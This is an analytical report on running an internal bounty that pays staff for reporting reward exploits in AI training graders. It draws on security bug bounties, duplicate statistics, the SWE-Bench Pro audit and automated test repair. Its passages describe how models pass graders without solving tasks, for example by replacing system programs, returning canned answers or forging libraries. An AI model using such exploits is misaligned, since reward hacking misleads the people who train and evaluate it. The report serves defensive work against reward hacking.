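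These are shares of all submissions, including many invalid ones. A searcher who has found a real exploit needs to know the share of valid reports that are duplicates, which is much higher. In Bugcrowd's public programs, 18% of submissions were valid and new, so duplicates were $39.5/(39.5+18)$, or about 69%, of the valid reports. This may be somewhat too high, because some duplicates could have repeated invalid reports.

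Browsers have much lower duplicate rates. Atefi and colleagues collected valid security reports from the Chromium and Firefox issue trackers and found that 3,905 of 25,358 (15%) were duplicates in Chromium and 1,262 of 6,066 (21%) in Firefox. These include reports from the browsers' own staff, who filed more than half of the reports for each browser. Some of the duplicates were not independent finds. When a Firefox report was incomplete, Mozilla sometimes opened a fuller one and marked the first as the duplicate. Atefi and colleagues excluded those cases when they studied rediscovery.

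The duplicate rate feeds directly into the payout. If a search costs $hw$ and has a chance $v$ of finding a valid exploit, and a share $d$ of valid finds are duplicates, the floor is

$$P_{\min} = \frac{hw}{v(1-d)}$$

In the running example, a four-hour search costs $400. Suppose it has a two-in-seven chance of finding a valid exploit. With no duplicates, the floor is $1,400. If 30% of valid finds are duplicates, the chance of earning the payout falls to one in five and the floor rises to $2,000. The company based its $2,500 payout on this second figure. The table shows the floor at the published rates.

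| Source of the duplicate rate | Share of all submissions | Share of valid reports | Floor in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atefi and colleagues, Chromium | Not given | 15% | $1,700 |
| Atefi and colleagues, Firefox | Not given | 21% | $1,800 |
| Bugcrowd, invitation-only programs | 32.1% | 47% | $2,600 |
| eWEEK, all Bugcrowd programs to March 2016 | 36% | 66% | $4,200 |
| Bugcrowd, public programs | 39.5% | 69% | $4,500 |

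The $2,500 payout no longer covers the cost of a search once more than 44% of valid finds are duplicates. Bugcrowd's invitation-only programs, each with 25 to 100 participants, are closest in size to the company's pool of 130, and their duplicate rate is slightly above 44%. But those programs mostly tested websites and apps, where many flaws are easy to find. The company runs an automated attacker first and excludes whatever it finds, which should remove many of the exploits that several people would otherwise have reported. A rate of 30% is plausible for that reason, but the company should measure its own rate.

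### Ways to reduce duplicates

The simplest way to prevent duplicate reports is to assign each person different tasks. Cuevas and colleagues held focus groups with 17 members of the five top-scoring teams in picoCTF 2019, a two-week online security competition in which 18,201 teams solved at least one challenge. The teams divided the work by specialty, which reduced duplicated work even when members lived far apart and hadn't worked together before. The competition made this easy because its organizers had sorted the problems into six categories and every problem had a solution. Reward exploits are harder to divide this way because nobody can tell searchers in advance which graders contain them.

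Giving each grader to only one person would also leave exploits unfound. Laszka and colleagues describe an experiment by Edmundson and others in which participants looked for seven vulnerabilities in some code. No individual found all seven, but a random half of the participants had a 95% chance of finding them all together. So the company might assign single tasks to one person each and let several people search the shared graders. For everything else, a board where people can reserve a task for two days would prevent some overlap while still letting those who know about a weak task choose it. Reservations need to expire, or people will claim promising tasks and leave them.

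Sharing the payout among everyone who reports an exploit before its repair would somewhat reduce the pressure to report first. Two finders of a High exploit would get $1,250 each. The average earnings from a search stay the same, since the company pays the same total, but the risk of earning nothing falls. However, finders could recruit friends to submit the same exploit. If one other person has found it independently, a finder who recruits a friend collects two of the three shares, or $1,667 between them. If the company instead paid later reporters on top of the full reward, every extra report would be profitable. The company could limit recruiting by giving shares only to reports that add something, such as a version of the exploit that works on more tasks.

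A list of known flaws that all 130 people can read would stop them from searching for exploits the company already knows about. Some of the open-source maintainers preferred to acknowledge duplicates because they thought ignoring one made another more likely. But a list can't help people who are already searching. Atefi and colleagues found that the chance of rediscovery was highest in the first few days after a report and then fell quickly, so a weekly update would come too late for many searchers. The list also conflicts with the company's secrecy rule, because an entry detailed enough to prevent a duplicate may be detailed enough to reproduce the exploit. An entry such as "Grader 3 lets a submission replace a system program" would be a reasonable compromise, at least until the flaw is repaired.

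Automatic matching would warn finders of a likely duplicate before they write a full report. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a mathematical study of bug bounties, cites research in which neural networks identified duplicate reports with up to 98% accuracy from their text and other data. Text would be less reliable for matching reports of grader exploits, because "returns the expected answer" describes unrelated exploits in hundreds of tests, while two very different scripts might depend on the same replaceable program. But grader reports contain a submission that a program can run, so once the company has a draft repair for an open report, it can check for duplicates by running each new submission against that repair. Someone could enter guesses into the matching tool to learn what colleagues have reported, but requiring a working exploit for each query would prevent most of this.

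Some bounty platforms penalize duplicates instead. HackerOne lowers the reporter's reputation score, which can affect access to later programs. In the *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* model, such penalties reduce the number of useless reports but can leave the company worse off, whereas handling reports more efficiently helps as long as the technology for doing so isn't too expensive. The model treats duplicates and invalid reports together and includes hackers who might attack the company, so it doesn't fit an internal bounty closely. A penalty would still be a poor choice for an internal bounty, because an employee can check whether an exploit works but often can't know whether a colleague has just reported it.

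### Estimating what remains from the overlap

Duplicates cost searchers money, but they also provide information about how many exploits are still unfound. Suppose two teams search the same tasks without seeing each other's results. The first finds 20 exploits and the second finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team therefore found half of the first team's exploits. If it finds half of all exploits, its 15 must be half of 30. This method is called capture–recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ finds and $m$ in common, the estimate is

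$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

The teams found 25 different exploits between them ($20 + 15 - 10$), so about 5 remain. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 8 exploits in common, the estimated total would be 37.5, leaving about 10 unfound, and with 12 in common it would be 25, leaving 2 unfound.

The teams have to count root causes, not affected tasks. Suppose both had also found a defect in a shared grader and counted it once for each of its 200 tasks. Their totals would be 220 and 215, with 210 in common. The estimate would be about 225, the number they had already found, and the company would wrongly conclude that nothing remained. Counting the defect once gives an estimate of about 30.5, which leaves between 4 and 5 unfound.

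Even with correct counting, the method usually underestimates what remains, because it assumes that every exploit is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 50 exploits, and eight are so easy that both teams always find them. Of the other 42, the first team finds 12 and the second finds 7, and by chance they would have about 2 in common ($12 \times 7 / 42$). The teams again find 20 and 15 exploits, with 10 in common, so the method still estimates a total of 30, which would leave 5 unfound when there are actually 25.

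The easy exploits make the second team look more thorough than it is. More generally, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two teams' chances of finding a given exploit, and $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ their averages over all $N$ exploits. The estimate is then roughly

$$\hat{N} \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2}{\bar{p}_1 \bar{p}_2 + \text{Cov}(p_1, p_2)}$$

If exploits that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate falls below the true number. In the example, the teams' average chances of finding an exploit are 0.4 and 0.3 and the covariance is 0.08, so the estimate is 30 when the true number is 50.

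Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find a limited pool of browser vulnerabilities quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Flaws in graders probably vary as much in how easy they are to find. Comparing two runs of Rajan's automated attacker would not have shown that it missed five faulty science graders.

The bias can also go the other way if the teams look for different things. Atefi and colleagues found that internal staff and outside researchers reported significantly different types of vulnerability. If the company's engineers search for defects in shared graders while its contractors search for weak tests, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

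Ordinary bounty reports are a poor basis for the calculation, because people have little reason to submit an exploit that they know someone has reported. If the second team did not report 5 of the 10 shared exploits, it would appear to have found only 10 exploits, 5 of them shared, and the estimate would rise from 30 to 40. The company would do better to pay two mixed teams a fixed fee to search the same sample of tasks, keep their results separate, and have each team record everything it finds. The company should keep searching if the estimate shows many exploits remaining, but even if it shows few, there may be many that neither team knows how to find.

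## Checking reports and repairing graders

Someone has to check every report a bounty brings in, including the wrong ones. Once language models made reports easy to write, checking became the main problem for several security bounties. The fullest record comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blogs about the reports it receives.

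### The flood of reports at curl

In September 2025, curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several team members. Most reports described no real security problem.

Stenberg (2026) reported in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the share of reports identifying real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. At 15%, the team assesses about seven reports for each real vulnerability, and at 5% it assesses 20. One week in January 2026 began with seven reports in sixteen hours. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* records that some described real bugs but none was a vulnerability. The bounty ended on January 31. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's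 *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, curl blamed the payments for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

The worthless reports then nearly stopped. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, with about twice as many reports arriving as in 2025. Ending the payments may have helped, but AI tools were also improving at the time. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, described the same trend, and curl's decision can't explain it in those projects.

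Better reports didn't reduce the curl team's workload. In late May, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was getting more than one report a day. At a 15% confirmation rate, that is about one real vulnerability a week, compared with at most one every six weeks or so in September 2025. Each vulnerability needs a patch, a public advisory and an investigation of when the bug first appeared.

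curl then refused all vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In early August, Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) described great relief among the maintainers and no known harm to users, though he added that it was too soon to be sure. The reports kept coming afterwards. Since October 26, finders have had to post vulnerabilities of low or medium severity on curl's public bug tracker, where anyone can help with them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in the last few years fell below high severity.

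Curl's second crisis is more worrying than its first for the third premise, that reports cost less to check than they are worth. A bounty is worthwhile only if the value of an accepted report, $V$, exceeds the payout plus $c/q$, where $c$ is the cost of a check and $q$ is the share of reports that are good. By the second crisis, curl's payout had fallen to zero and $q$ had roughly tripled, yet the team still couldn't cope. Part of the reason is that $V$ was often tiny. Stenberg describes AI models finding strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. The reports are correct, but fixing the flaws protects almost nobody.

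### Google and Intel

Google asked for better evidence before it paused part of its open-source bounty. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google announced in March that some tiers would need stronger proof, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its service for testing open-source programs with unusual inputs. On October 1, it nevertheless stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* reports that Google promised an update by the first quarter of 2027. The program still accepts reports about its software supply chain, and Google's cloud bounty may accept some of the product flaws.

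The stronger proof requirement covered only some tiers, so the pause doesn't show that demanding proof fails. Google is also relying on proof elsewhere. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google's new preference for concise reports that contain only a reproducer (a file or script that triggers the bug) and whatever else reviewers need to confirm the bug. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026.

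Intel's case is harder to interpret because the company gave no reason for suspending its bounty program. The program had paid up to $100,000 per flaw, and in September 2026 Intel replaced it with what it calls a "responsible disclosure program without bounties", as Phoronix's *Intel Appears To End Its Bug Bounty Program* reported. Phoronix was guessing when it linked the move to AI-written reports. The old program had been useful, accounting for 105 of the 231 vulnerabilities Intel addressed in 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel suspends bug bounty program that paid up to $100,000 per flaw*. The same article says that HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for flaws in widely used open-source software, paused submissions on March 27. In that case, HackerOne did mention AI, saying that it was increasing the coverage and speed of vulnerability discovery.

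### Filters, limits and deposits

curl had tried several filters before it gave up on paying. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports Stenberg's account of them. A form that made reporters declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree, but not well enough.

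The company with 1,000 tasks wouldn't have the problem with new accounts, because it knows who its 130 people are. It could also put more trust in people whose earlier reports held up. curl's experience with AISLE, a company that searches for vulnerabilities with AI, suggests that a finder's record is informative. AISLE (2026) reports that curl accepted as valid 28 of the 29 findings it submitted in August 2026. The source is a press release about AISLE's own success, which also quotes Stenberg's praise, but curl did ask AISLE for a full review. The company could read reports sooner when they come from people with good records, but it should still check them.

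Limits on intake are cruder. If each person can have only five reports open at once, the queue can never exceed 650, and people have a reason to send their best reports first. The company could also open the bounty only for a few weeks before each training run, when a repair is most useful. When curl reopened in August, Stenberg expected a rush of saved-up reports with more duplicates than usual, and the company should expect the same when its bounty reopens.

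Closing reports automatically saves the most time when a program can recognize the bad ones. The curl project now closes minor reports that arrive through its private channel and asks the finder to post them publicly, but a maintainer still has to judge the severity. A grader report is much simpler to check because a program can run the submission. If the submission doesn't pass the grader, the program can close the report and return the log before anyone reads it.

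These measures don't give finders much reason to check their own reports. Finders do the validation, but most of the benefit goes to the organization, which would otherwise have to reject the invalid reports. In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags analyze this problem and use a model to compare existing remedies, such as requiring a minimum accuracy or limiting how often people report, with a new one that rewards validation. Validating takes some people longer than others, so a uniform rule demands too much of some finders and too little of others. A reward lets each person decide how much validation is worthwhile.

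A small calculation, simpler than their model, shows where the problem comes from. Suppose a finder has a suspicion with a chance $p$ of being right. Checking it costs the finder $v$, writing the report costs $s$, and an invalid report forfeits a deposit $D$. A finder who checks first avoids writing and losing the deposit on suspicions that turn out to be wrong, so checking pays only if

$$(1-p)(s+D) > v$$

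Suppose the chance $p$ that a suspicion is correct is one in four, and half an hour of checking costs $50. If a language model can write the report for $5 and there is no deposit, checking first saves the finder an average of only $3.75, so they will send the suspicion unchecked. With a $75 deposit that is lost if the report is wrong, checking saves an average of $60 and becomes worthwhile.

At least one security bounty charges for reports. Firedancer, software for running the Solana blockchain, charges 1 SOL, a unit of Solana's currency, for each one. A deposit also deters people who can't check at all. With a payout $P$, sending an unchecked report is worthwhile only if

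$$p > \frac{s+D}{P+D}$$

With the company's $2,500 payout and a $75 deposit, the finder's threshold is about 3%. Without a deposit, it would be 0.2%. The 3% threshold happens to be close to the company's own break-even point. If a check costs $75 and an accepted High-tier report leaves the company $2,500 better off after the payout, the company loses money on average by checking any report with less than a 3% chance of being right.

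Taking $75 from an employee who reported a problem in good faith would be odd, though, and may be illegal in some places. A company could get a similar effect by giving everyone an allowance of, say, ten report checks. An invalid report would use up one check and a valid report would add two, while a duplicate should not change the allowance.

### What checking costs the company

Suppose the bounty brings in 280 reports. Of these, 70 describe distinct High-tier exploits, and the rest are duplicates, mistakes or reports that fall outside the rules. Checking each report takes an engineer 45 minutes, which costs $75 at $100 an hour. Checking all 280 costs the company $21,000, or $300 per exploit. With the $2,500 payout, each exploit costs $2,800.

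Now suppose people start using language models to write reports and send ten times as many, without finding any more exploits. Each of the 130 people would need to send only about 22 reports.

| Reports | Time per check | Checking cost per exploit | Total cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 45 minutes | $300 | $2,800 |
| 2,800 | 45 minutes | $3,000 | $5,500 |
| 2,800 | 5 minutes | About $330 | About $2,830 |

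At $5,500 per exploit, the bounty costs more than the $5,000 the company can expect to lose by leaving an exploit in place. It stops paying for itself at about 2,330 reports, or 33 per exploit. Time is also a constraint, because 2,800 checks of 45 minutes take 2,100 hours, roughly a full working year for one person. At five minutes each, they take 233 hours.

Quick checks matter even more for lower-value exploits. A valid report of a Medium exploit leaves the company $140 after the payout, so more than half of the reports have to be valid to cover $75 checks, compared with about 6% for five-minute checks.

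### Whether a program can do the checking

A five-minute check is realistic for many coding tasks because most of it can be automated. A program applies the submission to a fresh copy of the task and runs the grader. If the submission passes, the program runs both the submission and the reference solution on the finder's input and shows the reviewer the results. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the instruction covers that input and rules out the submission's result.

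The program has to stop when something goes wrong, as Rajan learned from two failures that raised no error. In one, a script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. In the other, the repair runs read exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted differed from the ones Rajan had verified. In a bounty, a mistake like that could mean denying someone a payout for a valid report or paying for a submission that nobody had really tested.

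curl's experience is a warning against expecting too much from runnable proof. Stenberg, in *ignore the slop*, says that AI-assisted reports now often include good reproducers, and the maintainers are overloaded all the same. What takes time is deciding whether the behavior is a vulnerability. When someone scanned curl with Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, in May 2026, the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, the security team had reduced them to one. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

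The same thing could happen with graders when the instruction allows more than one result. For 40 randomly chosen patches that Rajan's two models had reviewed, a third model agreed with 90% of the first model's decisions about which were wrong and 88% of the second's. No person labeled the cases, so the agreement doesn't show that the models were right.

Still, grader reports are easier to handle in some ways. The company can measure how many tasks an exploit affects and estimate how often its model would try it, whereas curl's maintainers can't find out how many applications use an unusual combination of options. The company also doesn't have to write public advisories or get outside users to install the repair.

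### Reports without a runnable proof

When a model does the grading, a program can confirm that a response scores high but not that the response is bad. Reporters can avoid this problem by submitting two responses that are identical except for one false sentence, but many reports about rubrics won't come in that form. If three people each spend half an hour reading a disputed response, at $100 an hour, the check costs $150. If one report in four is valid, checking adds $600 to the cost of each exploit. That is affordable for a flaw in a rubric used by hundreds of tasks, but far too much for a flaw in one task.

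Some coding exploits also need human review. SWE-Bench Pro V2 grades in a clean container, which removes anything an agent changed outside its patch. Dan and colleagues warn that this can't catch a forgery inside the patch, such as an imitation of a missing software library. They search patches for signs of forgery, including large new directories that resemble an outside library, but someone may still have to decide whether such a directory is a forgery or a legitimate part of the solution.

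Other reports lack proof only because nobody saved it. In Rajan's audit of R2E-Gym, four tasks had exploits that passed, but the system had stored only excerpts of the exploit files. On two of these tasks, every passing exploit was described as using the same strategy as the official repair, and Rajan couldn't run them to tell whether they were really exploits. Someone who spots a suspicious attempt in a training log would have the same difficulty if the company kept the score but discarded the code. Storing the full submission for every rewarded attempt, at least for a few weeks, would make many more reports easy to check.

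Long tasks are also awkward to check. If an attempt takes six hours of computing, three clean runs take 18 hours, so the finder will have moved on to something else before a program can return an answer. The reviewer may still spend little time on the report, but the company should include the computing in $c$.

### Repairs that reject correct work

An accepted report does nothing for training until someone repairs the grader or removes the task. Rajan's early results show that having a language model write the repair, the obvious way to save labor, can go badly wrong.

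Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block exploits in tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A test is useful only if the reference solution passes it and the exploit fails it, so a program first ran each new test on the reference solution. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed the reference solution and would have rejected correct solutions. In a run without this check, one test asserted that a Django function decodes special characters, when it is supposed to encode them.

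A judging model had approved that test. Rajan asked a judge whether each new test would block its exploit, then ran the tests to check. Over four runs, the judge answered yes 92 times. Running the tests settled 61 of those verdicts and showed that 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed the reference solution, and in the other 16 it passed both the reference solution and the exploit. Most of the 31 unsettled verdicts were on tests that wouldn't run properly.

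Without the filter, the judge marked seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. No version of the process repaired more than two. Eight tasks is a small sample and Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model, so the exact rates may not matter much now. The judge's errors matter more, because a company could easily make the same mistake by closing a report because a model judged the repair successful.

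Automatic repair worked much better when Rajan accepted a test only after running it on both solutions. The process produced a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the training data of an open coding model, for all nine wrong patches in a sample from NVIDIA, and for all 23 SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks in which Rajan had found exploits. Models seem able to write useful repairs as long as the repairs are checked independently.

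But each of these tests is known only to stop particular patches. A test can also accept the reference solution and still reject other correct ones. For django-11133, the task about memoryview content, a careless repair might add a check that searches the submission for `bytes(value)`, the method the official fix uses. That check would block the canned answer and accept the reference solution, but it would also reject `value.tobytes()`, which produces the same bytes.

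The company therefore needs some honest solutions $H$ that differ from the reference solution $r$. A repaired grader $G'$ should reject the reported exploit $s$ and accept all of the honest work:

$$G'(s) = \text{fail}, \quad G'(r) = \text{pass}, \quad G'(h) = \text{pass} \ \text{ for every } h \in H$$

Past training attempts are an easy source for $H$ if someone has confirmed that they are correct. A grader that meets these conditions may still have other exploits.

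### How engineers repaired SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues' work on SWE-Bench Pro is the most detailed account of what it takes for people to check and repair graders. It was a benchmark audit without a bounty, but the engineers, like a bounty's reviewers, had to work through a list of claimed flaws, some of which were wrong.

Two earlier rounds had repaired 40 of the benchmark's container images and revised hundreds of instructions. In the third round, a language-model agent compared the instructions for each of the 731 tasks with that task's tests and reference solution, without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. The team also had four combinations of models and software attempt every task, and a judging model classified each failure as the agent's fault or the task's. This second check flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, for a total of 200.

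Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours checking every flag. Each worked in a programming language they use professionally. For every claim, they recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line that showed it. Urgent flags got a second independent review and then a third from the project team.

The flags were wrong on 45 of the 200 tasks. In 26 of those, the agent had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution, the kind of claim that most often proved wrong. Most of the flags were sound, a far better rate than curl's 15%. The auditing agent had six specific patterns to look for and a limited set of files to read, and nobody was paid per flag. A bounty can copy the first two conditions by giving finders a precise definition and a form with a field for the relevant line.

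After a final review, the team had edited 68 of the flagged tasks, left 43 unchanged, and discarded 89. To test an edited instruction, the team gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. That engineer tried to solve the task from the text alone, and the team kept the edit only if the solution passed the hidden tests. People who know the intended answer can easily overlook what an instruction leaves out, so this blind check is a good way to catch false rejections. It also takes a lot of work, since someone has to do the whole task. The team removed 16 of the repaired tasks before release.

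The engineers mostly did not repair weak tests, the flaw closest to a reward exploit. They discarded 33 tasks for this flaw and repaired one, by adding a check to an existing test. They had a rule against writing new tests. In one discarded task, the agent had to build a new storage layer, but the tests covered only its error handling, so a version that never stored or returned anything would pass. The 404 hours are therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to strengthen a weak test. The engineers also left many exploits in place, as Rajan's later attack showed.

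Other large repairs have missed exploits. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a maintenance release, fixed problems that its maintainers had found in about 30% of the tasks in version 2.0. Rajan found four wrong solutions that leaderboard entries had used to pass tasks in version 2, and the new release fixed none of the flaws that let them pass. Reviewers fix the flaws they know about, and a report with a working exploit is one way for them to learn about a flaw.

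### When to drop a task

Work like Dan and colleagues' takes about two hours per flagged task, which costs roughly $200 at $100 an hour. The company can afford that for its High-tier exploits, which would then cost about $3,000 each with 280 reports, but not for a Medium exploit, which leaves only $140 after the payout. For a single task, it is sensible to try an automatic repair, accept it if it meets the three conditions, and otherwise drop the task. Someone should track which kinds of task are dropped, because the model may learn things from tasks with hard-to-test results that it doesn't learn from the others.

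The company can withdraw a single task from training on the day it accepts a report, so a slow repair does little harm. Withdrawing a shared grader, however, would stop 200 tasks at once. A bad repair to it could reject correct work on all of them, so before using the new version, the company should check that every affected task's reference solution passes and an empty submission fails. Dan and colleagues did this for their whole benchmark, and all 642 reference solutions passed and all 642 empty patches failed. The test is easy to repeat after every change, but an empty patch is the easiest wrong answer to reject, so the company should also test every exploit it has paid for.

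## Incentives of engineers and contractors

Security bounties mostly pay outsiders, who can find flaws but rarely had the chance to introduce them. Some programs bar their own staff, as the Humanity's Last Exam bounty did. An internal bounty pays only insiders, so the comparison with security bounties is weakest on the fourth premise, that pay does not lead insiders to plant, hoard or neglect flaws.

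### Planting a flaw

Suppose a contractor writes 20 tasks from one template and gives them all a comparison function that skips its checks when an output file has no header line. Once the tasks are in use, a friend reports the flaw and the two split the $2,500 High payout. The company runs an automated attacker on new tasks that might find the flaw first, but the contractor can run a similar attacker at home and adjust the flaw until that attacker misses it.

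Something similar happened at Siemens without any bounty. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), from about 2014 to May 2016 a contract employee in Pennsylvania put hidden code into programs he had designed so that they would malfunction after a certain date. A press account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Insider Logic Bombs* (2019) adds that the programs were spreadsheets for managing equipment orders, and that he charged a fee each time he fixed them. He was sentenced to six months in prison. The case shows that paying someone to repair their own work can be enough of a motive for planting faults, though one case is not enough to estimate how common this is.

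How tempting planting is depends on what the person would lose. If the planter's share of the payout is $P$, getting caught would cost $J$, and the chance of getting caught is $d$, planting pays on average when

$$d < \frac{P}{P+J}$$

For a contractor who earns $50,000 a year from the company and would get $1,250, the threshold is about 2%. In the last week of a contract, when the contractor has only $4,000 left to lose, it is 24%. For an engineer who earns $200,000 a year and would get half of a $25,000 Critical payout, it is about 6%. These figures leave out prosecution and conscience, which deter most people, but they suggest that the company should worry most about large payouts and people who are about to leave.

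Proving intent would be hard, because a saboteur could have written the same single-value memoryview test that Django's volunteers presumably wrote in good faith.

### Holding back and tipping off

An engineer who notices in March that submissions can replace Python on a shared grader might wait until May to report it. The company's rules could encourage this if payouts rise before each new model or if the bounty opens only for a few weeks at a time. Waiting for a payout to rise from $2,500 to $5,000 is worthwhile if the chance that someone else reports the exploit first is below 50%. The company can remove most of the incentive to wait by accepting reports all year and paying people who reported earlier the difference if the payout rises within, say, six months.

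People also keep quiet because reporting is unpleasant. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 bounty hunters, two of whom said they might leave a potential bug unreported to avoid arguing about scope. An employee has even more reason to avoid that argument, because it would be with a colleague.

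The engineer who runs the automated attacker sees its results first and could tip off a contractor about an exploit before entering it in the log of known issues. The contractor would report it, and the two would split the bounty.

The bounty platform HackerOne said that an employee with access to its database of reports between April 4 and June 23, 2022 had stolen customers' reports to resubmit them for profit. The Stack (2022) reports that the employee had contacted seven customers outside the platform, and that he called the claims baseless. HackerOne learned of the problem from a customer who found a duplicate report suspicious, according to PortSwigger's *Vulnerability disclosure platform shares details of incident* (2022).

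The company gives priority to the first report of an exploit, so copying a filed report earns nothing. The profitable tips are about exploits that nobody has filed yet. People who run the attacker, read training logs or triage reports therefore shouldn't be eligible for payouts on anything they could have seen in that work.

### Why other work suffers

Neglect requires no dishonesty, so it is probably the most common of the four harms. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the standard economic account of it. In their model, a worker divides effort $t = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$ among several tasks, at a personal cost $C(t)$. The employer sees only noisy measures of the results, $x$, and pays the wage

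$$w = \alpha^{T}x + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is fixed pay and $\alpha$ sets how much each measure adds. The worker then chooses whatever effort is best for them. Knowing this, the employer looks for the $\alpha$ that maximizes

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

Here $B(t)$ is the benefit of the work, and the last term is the cost of making the worker's income uncertain. That cost grows with the noise in the measures, $\Sigma$, and with the worker's dislike of risk, $r$.

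In the case Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze most closely, the burden on the worker depends only on total attention, not on how it is divided among tasks. Raising the pay for one task then draws attention away from the others. They give the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics argue that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

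At the company, accepted exploit reports play the role of test scores. If a report pays $2,500 and an engineer has a one-in-five chance of success in four hours, each hour of searching earns the engineer an average of $125 on top of their salary. An hour spent reviewing a colleague's change to a shared grader earns nothing extra. Suppose that hour of review has a 10% chance of preventing an exploit with an expected cost of $5,000. The review is then worth $500 to the company, while an hour of searching, with a 5% chance of finding such an exploit, is worth $250. Each hour the engineer moves from review to searching loses the company $250 in protection and costs it an average of $125 in bounties.

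Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding one activity gets weaker as the activities competing with it become harder to measure. A fixed wage can be best even when the employer has a good measure of some of the work. They suggest this may explain why a magazine pays a freelancer by the word and a staff reporter a salary.

The model's implications for contractors are less discouraging. If the company pays them per task, they already have an incentive to write many tasks quickly, and nobody measures the strength of the tests. Bounty reports would provide a rough measure. A bounty could then correct the distortion created by per-task pay, but only if the reports have consequences for whoever wrote the weak tests.

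### Motives other than money

Akgul and colleagues also asked 159 hunters to rate the factors that matter to them, and estimated a worth $\pi$ for each. The chance that a hunter prefers factor $j$ to factor $k$ is

$$\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_j + \pi_k}$$

Money ranked first among the benefits, with a worth of 0.191, followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). Reputation came second to last (0.048), ahead of only merchandise and similar gifts. By the formula, a hunter would put money above learning only 53% of the time and above reputation 80% of the time.

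The worst difficulty for hunters was slow or missing responses from the people running a program, followed by lower rewards than expected. Five of the 24 interviewees suspected that companies trick hunters to avoid paying them. The respondents were volunteers still active in bounties, so the sample probably excludes people who quit because of bad experiences.

This suggests that the company should reply within days and explain every reduced payout. A leaderboard is probably less useful, although an employee's reputation with managers can affect promotion in a way that a hunter's ranking doesn't. The hunters also valued legal safe harbor, a promise that a company won't take legal action against people who follow its rules. The company could promise in writing that attacking the test copy of a grader is not misconduct, and that reporting a senior engineer's mistake won't affect anyone's contract.

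That promise matters most to the contractors. *Bounty Everything* (Ellis and Stevens, 2022) draws on interviews with bounty hunters and describes their work as piecework, with payment conditions that vary greatly between companies. Ellis and Stevens argue that bounty programs take in a diverse workforce but deny it the job security and access that core security staff have. They consider this gap far wider than the one between temporary and permanent employees at companies such as Google and Apple.

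The company's 100 contractors could end up in a similar position. Exploits in the shared graders earn up to $25,000, but the 30 engineers maintain those graders and know the code. Contractors mostly see individual tasks, where flaws earn $10 or $100. If the company wants contractors to search the shared graders, it has to give them a working copy and let them read the code.

Relying on payouts would also make a contractor's income erratic. Someone who spends a 40-hour week on ten searches, each with a one-in-five chance of earning the High payout, would earn $5,000 on average but has an 11% chance of earning nothing. In interviews by Akgul and colleagues, one participant described going weeks without finding a bug as depressing, and four said they kept a full-time job for financial stability.

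The engineers, who probably resemble the incidental researchers in Google's data, don't face that risk, because their salary covers the time. But it is hard to decide which of their hours should qualify for a bounty. If an engineer can claim a payout for an exploit found during a normal code review, the company pays twice for the same hour. If only exploits found in the evening qualify, engineers have a reason to save daytime discoveries until after work.

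### The record of internal bounties

Some software companies have run internal bounties for security flaws. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, describes the first season of its program, Hack.DT. Employees reported flaws to an internal security team and earned between $2.50 and $1,000 for each valid one, depending on severity. They found nearly twice as many flaws as the company had expected, which used up the reward pool, and Dynatrace doubled the budget.

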